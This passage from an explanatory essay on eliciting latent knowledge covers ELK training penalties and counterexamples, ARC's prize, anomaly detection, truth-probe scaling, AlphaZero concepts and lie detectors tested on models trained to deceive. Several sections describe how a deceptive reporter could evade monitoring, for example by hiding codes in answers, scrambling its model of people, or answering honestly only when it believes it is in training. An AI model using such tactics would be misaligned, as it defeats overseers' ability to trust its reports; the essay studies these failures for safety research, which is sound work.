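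But looking up answers in the predictor can be slow too. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes, where answering almost any question means checking a large share of them. If the human inferences needed in training are fairly easy, the computation they require stays fixed while the translator's keeps growing. Researchers could add questions that are very hard to answer by human reasoning, but the translator has to do better on them. Asking what an encrypted message says won't work, because the predictor may be unable to decode it either.

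*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this counterexample as less discouraging than the earlier ones, because there may be a clever dataset on which the translator is reliably faster. The report would also accept a partial success. If translation were only a useful shortcut, the fastest reporter would still contain a direct translator somewhere inside it.

For probes, the equivalent of a penalty on computation is a limit on size. This excludes a probe that simulates a person's reasoning from scratch, but it doesn't distinguish between two features that the network has already computed. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 activations does 4,096 multiplications whether it detects that the diamond is present or that a person would believe it is. To distinguish these features by computation, the penalty would have to count the work the network did before the probe read its activations.

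### Penalising late variables

The third penalty does count that work. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalizing it for all the computation that produced them, plus its own. The predictor computes the footage last, and a reporter that relies on the footage to answer a question about the diamond looks suspicious.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips hours later. The direct translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the rip, because until then it can't determine whether people will find out.

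The counterexample is the robber from earlier, who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. Once he has rigged the camera, people will believe the diamond is present whether or not he goes on to steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "present" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so.

To see why training might favour this reporter, suppose the predictor works through an evening in 100 steps. Any rigging of the camera happens at step 10, whether the diamond is still there is settled at step 60, and the footage is complete at step 100. In 20 of the 1,000 training scenes, someone rigs the camera but then leaves the diamond alone, so the human label, "present", is correct. The table leaves out the reporter's own computation.

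| Reporter answers when | Steps in 980 ordinary scenes | Steps in 20 rigged scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footage is complete | 100 each | 100 each | 100,000 |
| The diamond's fate is settled | 60 each | 60 each | 60,000 |
| The diamond's fate or people's belief is settled | 60 each | 10 each | 59,000 |

All three reporters get every label right. The penalty works against the plain human simulator in the first row, which needs far more steps than the direct translator in the second. But the reporter in the third row needs slightly fewer steps than the direct translator. When a robber later rigs the camera and does take the diamond, this third reporter answers "present" at step 10 and never reaches the theft.

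This failure still offers some hope, because the third reporter has to track the diamond to answer questions about the ordinary scenes. Christiano and colleagues think researchers might be able to separate this tracking from the shortcut by having people, with AI help, search for shortcuts that do well under the penalty. They considered it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this.

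A probe can read earlier layers, but an ordinary probe reads the same layer for every scene. This makes the robber more dangerous in one respect. Suppose that at an early layer the network has computed what people will believe but not yet what happens to the diamond. The activations there are $c\,\hat h\,v$, with no feature for the model's own answer, so a probe trained on correct labels learns to follow opinion whatever the value of $c$, and it gets a perfect training score. A rule that picks the earliest layer with a good score on easy questions, like the one used with Alice and Bob, would choose this layer.

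In the experiments with Alice and Bob, and in those with allies and rivals, probing earlier layers helped because the late layers carried the answer the model was about to give. A model has to compute its answer by the end of the network, but nothing similar forces it to compute human opinion late.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

Researchers could penalise a reporter according to how many predictors it works with, which could favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which means something only if those nodes represent what the translator assumes, so its answers would be gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the nodes for the video, so it will work with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

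A bad reporter can evade this by memorising what its own predictor looks like. It checks a few details at random before each answer, simulates a person if they match, and talks nonsense if they don't. It then works with only one predictor and does little extra computation. Memorising the predictor would be expensive if the predictor were complicated, but a predictor can be simple to describe and still enormous, as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. (It would also need to describe where the atoms start, including those that make up people, so Christiano and colleagues don't regard the question as completely settled.)

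A linear probe doesn't need any such trick. Suppose a second network encodes exactly the same information as the first, but with its activations rotated, so that $a' = Qa$. A probe with weights $w$ on the first network corresponds to one with weights $Qw$ on the second. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between $w$ and $Qw$ is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64}.$$

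The original probe is then almost useless on the second network, whichever feature it follows, so its failure to transfer is not evidence that it is a direct translator.

Real networks behave somewhat like this. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both of which have 4,096 activations per position. On two datasets about harmful content, probes for the model's own output had an average AUROC of 0.73 after the move, and probes for the correct label had 0.54. At first sight this supports the idea that truth is more specific to each model. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the average over both kinds of probe rose from 0.64 to 0.84 once the researchers described each activation by its similarity to those for 300 shared examples, called anchors. A rotation leaves such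 similarities unchanged:

$$\cos(Qa,\, Qa_i) = \cos(a,\, a_i).$$

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about components that track whether an answer is faithful to its context. Scores transferred poorly between unrelated models, and aligning the models' weights recovered part of the loss. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred between model families using only 48 anchor prompts, although the models were small and had been told to lie. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), two Pythia models of different sizes could share sparse probes on most subjects. Models therefore seem to partly share features that correlate with truth, once researchers correct for the different coordinates. Penalising a probe for transferring after this correction could penalise a good truth probe as much as a human simulator.

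### Penalising inconsistency

People could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. If it reports tampering in one scene but not in an almost identical one where the tampering is invisible, it is probably a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler sign. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Normally there is a 1 percent chance that the SmartVault stops him and a 1 percent chance that it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Let $X$ be an innocent-looking property of the SmartVault's actions, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that these reads can corrupt the camera, so given $X$ it puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent. People notice $X$ but don't see its importance, so they still think the chance of tampering is 1 percent.

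Given $X$, the predictor assigns a probability of about 50 percent to the diamond appearing safe. A person who sees an apparently safe diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore assigns each a probability of about 25 percent.

| Probability given $X$, in percent | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49 | 25 |
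| The SmartVault stops the robber | 1 | 25 |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5 | 6 |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5 | under 1 |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and successful defence almost never occur together, although the two are unrelated in reality. This pattern arises because a person chooses between them as explanations of the same picture. Penalising such patterns would favour the direct translator without anyone having to know what happened in any scene.

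The counterexample is a reporter that starts with human simulation, looks for patterns that people would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to hide them. To choose the right adjustments, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong. This would take a lot of computation if it had to run the full predictor many times, but it might find enough of the errors using a model only twice as large as the human one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They say their argument against the penalty is far from conclusive.

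I think this penalty is more promising for linear probes than for large reporters, because a weighted sum can't search its own answers for suspicious patterns. Researchers could train one probe for tampering and another for whether the diamond is safe, then see how often both give high scores when $X$ is present. They would need probes whose scores work as probabilities, which training on human labels may not produce, and a case in which the two events are unrelated. In most thefts they are related, because people usually tamper with cameras to steal something.

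### Which penalties have had a test?

Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals is the closest test of both reading from earlier layers and penalising large weights. Ordinary regularised probes followed the truth at an earlier layer but not at late ones. This is evidence for reading early and against relying on small weights, but only where the competing signal is the model's own planned answer, so it leaves the robber's case open.

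Researchers routinely limit the size of probes, usually to stop a probe from computing the answer itself. That is a different goal from making the probe track the truth rather than human opinion, and the Othello experiments couldn't test which of the two a probe tracks. The transfer studies measure how well probes transfer between models but don't penalise poor transfer in training. Contrast-consistent search does train for consistency, but only between the two answers to one question, and any set of yes/no answers can satisfy that. Checking for strange correlations between different scenes and asking questions that require a lot of computation from a human simulator both still seem to be untested ideas.

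### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose training methods that could handle its counterexamples. ARC reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize by dealing with every counterexample published so far, even if it didn't work. ARC described how each main family of proposals could fail, sometimes using a counterexample it had already published or one very close to it.

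| Training would favour | Reason | How a bad reporter could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary when the footage doesn't | Only the translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a hidden theft | It picks at random among the events people consider possible |
| A reporter that is no help in predicting people | A human simulator contains a model of people | It contains the same model in scrambled form |
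| Answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Answers that change gradually | A slightly faster theft is still a theft | The predictor's state can jump, as when "not" enters a sentence |
| Reading little of the predictor's state | The translator doesn't need the footage | What people will believe may take less reading than the truth |
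| A compressed state that still answers questions | Compression could remove the details of the footage | It stores what people would conclude |
| Sensible answers after an edit to the state | Editing a real cause should change its effects | It sets aside one easily edited part as a signal to answer "what if" questions |
| Small changes as predictors grow | An honest reporter might need only small updates | When a new way of predicting appears, it adds a human simulator for it |
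| A predictor that consults a model of human reasoning | Honest descriptions let that model do useful work | It describes an imaginary computer running whatever calculation it needs |

Rewarding a reporter for varied answers isn't enough, because a bad reporter can vary its answers at random. Suppose people who look at certain scenes think there is a 30 percent chance of theft. The bad reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness and answer "stolen" for 30 percent of those scenes. Its answers then vary between scenes that look identical, as the direct translator's do, but they are unrelated to which diamonds are gone.

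The fourth proposal has an exact equivalent for a linear probe. One version of it imagines a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "present", while the direct translator's stays the same. For a linear probe, however,

$$|w\cdot a - w\cdot a'| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a - a'\rVert,$$

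so the most its score can change for a given change in activations depends only on the length of $w$. Asking the probe to change gradually is then the same as penalising large weights, which favours whichever feature is larger.

Some entrants proposed training several reporters and choosing ones that agree. The organisers replied that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and that agreement may favour the human simulators. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues had recommended training reporters with many different penalties and datasets, and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that works in training and then fails is most likely doing something like human simulation, so a warning that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for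 being alarming or for disagreeing with one another.

This is cheap to do with linear probes, but false alarms add up. If each of five probes wrongly reports tampering in 2 percent of honest scenes, and they make these mistakes independently, at least one of them does so in

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6 \text{ percent}$$

of those scenes. The five probes also have to differ in the right way. Five with different penalties on the same late layer might all follow the same opinion feature.

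The Alignment Research Center was pleased with the number and quality of the proposals. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected.

### From penalties to explanations

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. In November 2022, Christiano developed a related idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would start from scenes without tampering and explain how the predictor's computation leads it to expect a diamond on camera. The explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new scene, they would check whether the same explanation still holds. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two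 frames, the picture is unchanged but the explanation fails. This approach doesn't need a reporter or any label for the theft. However, a new and legitimate way of protecting the diamond might also break the usual explanation.

Christiano suggested trying the idea in small artificial worlds, such as a grid with a diamond, two cameras and a robber. But he expected ordinary training to succeed there too, since the human simulator would have no particular advantage, so success there would be little evidence that the penalties above help. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that, on language models, EleutherAI's detectors based on a model's mechanisms didn't consistently outperform simpler ones that used only its activations.

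According to a member of ARC, this line of work was "mostly on the back burner" by 2026, and nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC is now working on predicting a network's behaviour from its weights. For one simple type of network with random weights, it has produced a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs.

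ARC also plans to monitor networks during training. If a network could hide its algorithm in its weights, it might be impossible to recover the algorithm by inspecting the network after training, a concern similar to the one raised by the scrambled human simulator from the prize. The same member writes that ARC considers this monitoring necessary if probes are to remain reliable when a network has adapted to defeat them.

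Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that an explanation of why a model predicts well in training could show when it will stop doing so, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he considers less than 50 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

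## Do successes on present models say anything about models that know more than people?

Researchers have mostly tested probes on questions people could already answer, because someone has to know whether a probe is right. But people want probes for cases where a model has better information than they do. On questions people can already answer, the truth matches informed human opinion, so a human simulator would pass most of the same tests as a direct translator.

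The tests may still be relevant. A model that predicts events needs to represent what is going on, even when people don't know what that is. If truth probes work across many subjects, and work better on larger models, it is reasonable to expect them to work on some questions that nobody can answer.

### Truth probes on larger models

Bao and colleagues found that probes transfer more reliably between kinds of statement in newer and larger models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of size much more thoroughly by training probes on 20 language models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels.

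The truth task takes facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of records, and presents each fact as a pair of statements that differ only in the answer. In one pair, one statement has Bruce Darnell serving in the United States Army, and the other has him serving in the United States Marine Corps. Each wrong answer is the right answer for someone else, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the wording.

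They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 on the largest, with 72 billion. For a model with $N$ billion parameters, the results fit

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

so each doubling in size lowers the error by about 14 percent. In the other four families, a doubling lowered it by between 7 and 24 percent. Larger models also needed fewer labels. With $D$ labels, the error on Qwen2.5 was roughly

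$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 10,000 labels, this gives an error of about 0.28 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest, using a probe that reads every layer and every word. Linear probes that read one layer at the last word also improved with model size, following a power law.

A falling error could mean that larger models represent truth more clearly, or only that they know more facts. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the facts, and a probe scores the truths it knows at 1, the falsehoods it knows at 0 and everything else at 0.5. A random true statement then outranks a random false one unless the model knows neither, in which case they tie. The error is

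$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)^2.$$

An error of 0.18 corresponds to $k = 0.40$, and an error of 0.056 to $k = 0.67$. The whole improvement could therefore come from a model that knows two thirds of the facts instead of two fifths, with a perfect probe in both cases.

Another of Wu and Wei's tasks is some evidence against this. A user makes a true or false claim, the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect when the assistant has agreed with a false claim. Wu and Wei used only facts for which a chat version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model had correctly judged both the true and the false claim, yet the error still fell with model size. But only about an eighth of the pairs passed this filter, and a quarter would pass if the model guessed at random, so the small model may not have known many of the facts that passed.

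Neither explanation helps separate truth from human opinion, because the labels come from a public record. A probe that followed that record would score as well as one that followed the truth, and at very low error rates it would score better. If a random 1 percent of the record's labels were wrong, a perfect direct translator would have a measured error of 1 percent, while a probe that reproduced the record could reach zero. The trend is encouraging evidence of how much information a probe can read from large models, but continuing it on the same labels would not reveal when the probe had started to follow the record instead of the model.

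### A chess program that learned without people

Language models unsurprisingly represent human concepts, since they learn from human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess better than any person when it combines its neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned by playing against itself, so any human concepts in the network can't have been copied from human games or books.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with sparse linear probes on layers of 16,384 activations each. Computer functions labelled positions from 100,000 recorded games. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and score things like king safety and how freely the pieces can move. The researchers wrote another 116 functions for simpler features such as forks and pins.

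The probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on which pieces each side had left, and king safety and mobility became important later. McGrath and colleagues also found that the probes usually couldn't reconstruct a concept completely, so AlphaZero's knowledge only partly matches the human concepts.

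This is good evidence that a network can exceed human ability and still represent things people have words for. Some concepts may be useful to any chess player, human or machine. However, the functions give correct labels by definition, and people can reliably tell whether a knight attacks two pieces at once. AlphaZero is better than people at choosing moves, but these labels didn't cover which move to play.

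Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went on to search AlphaZero for concepts that people lack:

1. Find positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero prefer different moves, so that the position depends on something the program learned late.
2. Let AlphaZero search for a move, and save the activations along the line of play it chooses ($z^+$) and along worse lines that it rejects ($z^-$).
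3. Find the sparsest vector $v$ for which $v \cdot z^+ \ge v \cdot z^-$ at each step. (The inequality is the other way round for plans that avoid something.)
4. Collect positions that illustrate the vector, and train an earlier version of the network on AlphaZero's choices in some of them. Keep the vector only if this helps the earlier version choose the same moves as AlphaZero in the others.
5. Keep it only if directions from AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than directions from human games do.

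The fourth step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000. Schut and colleagues then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters picked the same moves as AlphaZero in such positions more often than before.

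So researchers can extract knowledge from a stronger system without human labels and teach it to experts who didn't already have it. AlphaZero's own moves are a good enough standard for this because it plays better than the experts. But the filters favour knowledge that is easy to teach. They removed any concept that the earlier network couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could understand.

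Schut and colleagues also had a different aim from someone who trains a probe. They looked for whatever distinguished AlphaZero's choices and then taught it to people. An owner who asks whether the diamond is in the room is asking a question already in human terms, and an unnamed vector doesn't answer it.

### When a model's concepts aren't ours

The question and the model may not share any terms. Christiano and colleagues give several examples of this ontology mismatch:

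- People think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while an AI thinks in terms of atoms and empty space.
- People use the standard model of particle physics, while an AI understands matter as vibrating strings.
- An AI predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, which make no reference to what any individual believes or wants.
- An AI's internal computations don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept, at a higher or lower level than ours.

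Christiano and colleagues use the examples from physics because these are easy to think about, but don't consider them very likely. The last kind worries them most. They point out that researchers could recognise only some of the structure inside large language models. The models might use mostly human concepts that nobody has located yet, or might do part of their computation in ways that have no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues also thought models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability.

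A mild mismatch between people's concepts and a model's can be harmless. For example, a model trained on Othello represented pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, and researchers found this mismatch with the help of correct labels. If the mismatch is severe, there might be no good direction for a linear probe to find, and people's labels might not reveal the problem.

The best argument that language models will keep human concepts as they become more capable is that they have to predict human text. A model can't continue a police report well without some representation of theft, and a more capable model would still need one. It may add new concepts while keeping the old ones, as AlphaZero's network developed a concept of king safety along with ideas that grandmasters lacked.

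But to predict text, a model has to keep human concepts as people apply them. Suppose a model reads medical records and learns a complicated pattern of blood results that predicts deaths from a drug combination. No doctor has noticed the pattern. The model also has a feature for "harmful combination", which it learned because doctors write about harmful combinations. The pattern is active on this drug combination, but the "harmful combination" feature isn't, because no doctor would call the combination harmful. A probe trained on doctors' labels would find that feature, so it would work perfectly on every combination doctors understand and miss this one. Training a model to predict text may therefore preserve people's mistakes in applying their concepts, along with the concepts themselves.

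Whether this happens depends on how the model connects its new knowledge to the old concept. A model that also predicts deaths might link the pattern to "harmful", since both help with that prediction, and the probe would then detect the danger before the doctors did. The AlphaZero probes don't show whether this happens, because their labels covered features of the board that people already judge correctly.

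Christiano and colleagues see some hope even for a severe mismatch. They compare it to receiving the code for a simulation of our own world. Scientists might need tens of thousands of years to work out the rules without the code, but people who had it might need only a few years to learn how it corresponds to everyday objects, and the right answer might be obvious once they found it. This didn't satisfy the researchers, because they wanted to describe how people would recognise a correct translation for any model.

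### Would a more capable model predict its labellers better?

Burns and colleagues warned that more capable models may represent human opinion better, since they are better at predicting what people write. The risk of a human simulator could then grow along with the model's own knowledge.

There is some evidence on the other side. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) studies language models that play students of a given age who have read a given text. Real students' scores vary widely, but both of the Gemini models it describes scored almost perfectly. The more capable one, 3.7-Flash, was the less realistic student because its scores varied even less than those of 3.5-Flash-Lite.

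That doesn't show that the better model represents students less well. A model can accurately represent what a ten-year-old student would answer and still give the correct answer, especially after training that rewards correct answers. A probe reads activations, so it might find the student's answer even when the model doesn't output it. A human simulator also only has to represent the conclusion that labellers would usually reach about a given case, which requires much less than imitating a person realistically.

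Models also seem to get better with scale at estimating whether their own answers are correct, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. This gives a probe more to find. But models can get better at predicting labellers' judgments at the same time, and what a linear probe picks up depends on whether those predictions or the model's own judgments are easier to read from the activations when the two disagree.

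### Giving a model something to know

Researchers can train a model to hold a belief they choose, instead of waiting for a model that knows more than people. They then know what the probe should find.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method trained the model on ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true. The model then used the claim in related tasks, and it usually defended the claim when another model argued against it. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were much more fragile.

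Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted false claims. The probes mostly scored these claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims.

The probes were trained on questions where people and the model agree, but the two differ on the implanted claims. A human simulator would have picked 350°F, which is what real people believe. The probes instead followed the model, as a direct translator should.

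Two details weaken this conclusion. The documents presented the claim as accepted knowledge, so the model may also have learned that people believe it, in which case a human simulator would give the same answer. The probes also scored claims as true when the researchers had only asserted them in a system prompt. Models given a claim this way often abandoned it when challenged, so the probes may have detected what the prompt presented as true rather than a settled belief.

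In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and included 20 other facts they had left alone. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested them on the remaining topic. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this classification needn't mean the model disbelieves the falsehood. The generated documents used more words that express surprise than normal web pages do, and a probe might detect traces of that wording.

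*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial, so tests of lie detectors on such models are hard to interpret, whether the detector succeeds or fails.

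Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason openly about a hidden belief and then deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also checked two of the three families of models on unfamiliar tasks. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60 percent of cases when built on one base model and 78 percent when built on a newer one.

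They tested detectors on these models and on lies that a prompt had requested. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
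| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of the two probes fell less than their balanced accuracy. The probes could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chat responses no longer worked. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

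Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, every detector worked better on prompted lies as models became more capable. The detectors did much worse on the two models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, even though these had 27 billion parameters, well inside that range. So a reliable trend over size for lies produced in one way can be a poor guide to how well detectors work on lies produced in another.

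### Can such models stand in for superhuman knowledge?

Trained models can reproduce the gap between a model and its overseer, as Finke's do, but they must still have the ability they are hiding. If training a model to hide its skill at finding software vulnerabilities also damages that skill, a probe may fail because the model no longer has it. Finke's strongest model keeps the skill and resists extraction much better than earlier ones.

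A difference in concepts is harder to reproduce. Researchers have to write a belief down to implant it, so it is one that people can state and ask about, such as "the user is a woman" or "cakes bake at 450°F." A model may also store a belief differently when it learns it from 40,000 documents or a few thousand edited conversations than when it works it out over the whole of its training. Success on models with implanted beliefs shows that a probe can find a belief its labels don't cover, which is an important part of the problem, but it can't show that a translation exists for concepts that people lack.

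Verifying test cases adds another bias. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from beliefs that some method already detects. No verified test case covers the knowledge that would be most dangerous to miss, which is knowledge that leaves no sign in the model's reasoning or in its behaviour on other tasks.

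In studies of AlphaZero, by contrast, nobody chose what the model knew, and some of its knowledge was new to grandmasters, but the model doesn't answer questions or hide anything. The two kinds of study cover different parts of the problem, so combining their results means assuming that a probe that works on each part separately will also work when the parts occur together.

### Four conditions for a fair test

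A test that could distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator would meet these conditions:

1. **The model outperforms its labellers.** Otherwise, there is no better answer for the probe to find.
2. **The labels come from those labellers.** Correct labels from another source may teach the probe something that the labellers couldn't.
3. **The labellers' errors are systematic.** A probe can't learn to copy random slips, so avoiding them proves little.
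4. **Correct answers exist, but researchers use them only for scoring.** If they also help to train or choose the probe, the result doesn't apply to cases where nobody has them.

Suppose labellers get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the model's own account is wrong on 100. Even if the labellers also get all of those 100 wrong, the model is right on another 100 that they get wrong. Scoring these questions separately shows the difference between a direct translator, which gets them all right, and a human simulator, which gets none right. Over all 1,000 questions, their accuracies are 90 and 80 percent, which looks like a modest difference in quality.

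The table compares the main experiments with the four conditions.

| Experiment | Model outperforms labeller | Labels come from that labeller | Labeller's errors are systematic | Correct answers only for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board positions in Othello | No | Yes, a program | No errors | No |
| Truth probes on models of many sizes | No | Yes, a table of facts | Few errors, if any | No |
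| Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob | No | Yes, with correct labels | Bob's are, but he isn't the labeller | No |
| School science to college science | No | Yes | No | Yes, for the hard questions |
| Small model labelling for a large one | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Gender of a blog's author | Yes | No labels | Unknown | Yes |
| Tampering with several sensors | On most datasets | Yes, the sensors | Yes | Yes |
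| Human concepts in AlphaZero | At chess, but not on the labels | Yes, a program | No | No |
| New concepts in AlphaZero | Yes | No labels | Not applicable | AlphaZero's moves are the standard |
| Implanted false facts | No, the model is wrong | Yes, accepted facts | No | No |
| Verified hidden beliefs | Only about itself | No, researchers know the belief | No | No |

The experiments with small labelling models and with sensors come closest to testing this, and both gave encouraging but incomplete results. Neither labeller is a person, though, and a network is much more likely to represent the opinions of the people whose text it learned from. The sensor experiments are the better test in this respect because they trained the network to predict the sensors' readings, but sensors respond to a scene much more simply than a person does.

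With a small change to the experiment on authors' gender, researchers could train a probe on the annotators' labels and test it on the pairs that most annotators got wrong, using the bloggers' own reports as the correct answers. Researchers could also take harder questions from mathematics, with mathematicians' earlier guesses as the labels and machine-checked proofs as the correct answers.

### What could happen and what is likely

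Success on present models can't settle the worst-case question, because a single predictor with sufficiently alien concepts can defeat a method, however rare such predictors are. Failures don't settle it either, since a better method might exist. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology mismatch, the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones, made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

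Successes on present models are evidence about what is likely in models that know more than people. A probe trained on human labels might follow the model's own account even where people are wrong, follow it only where people are right, or track nothing stable. Suppose the initial probabilities of these possibilities are 30, 30 and 40 percent. A probe of either stable kind has a 90 percent chance of passing tests on known answers, and an unstable one has a 10 percent chance. On a fair test, the three chances of success are 80, 20 and 10 percent. The table shows how the probabilities would change after each success. The numbers are only for illustration.

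| The probe follows | Before any test | After success on known answers | After success on a fair test too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, even where people are wrong | 30% | 47% | 79% |
| The model, only where people are right | 30% | 47% | 20% |
| Nothing stable | 40% | 7% | 1% |

Success on known answers is relevant evidence, since it raises the probability that the probe works above human level from 30 to 47 percent. But the odds between the two stable possibilities remain even, because both predict the same results. More experiments of this kind, on larger models or more subjects, would raise the 47 percent to at most 50.

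Further successes can raise confidence that a probe reports what the model knows only if a probe that predicts human judgments would perform differently on the same tests. Such tests still have to use questions whose answers somebody can eventually find, so they are better evidence about knowledge that people haven't reached yet than about knowledge they have no concepts for.
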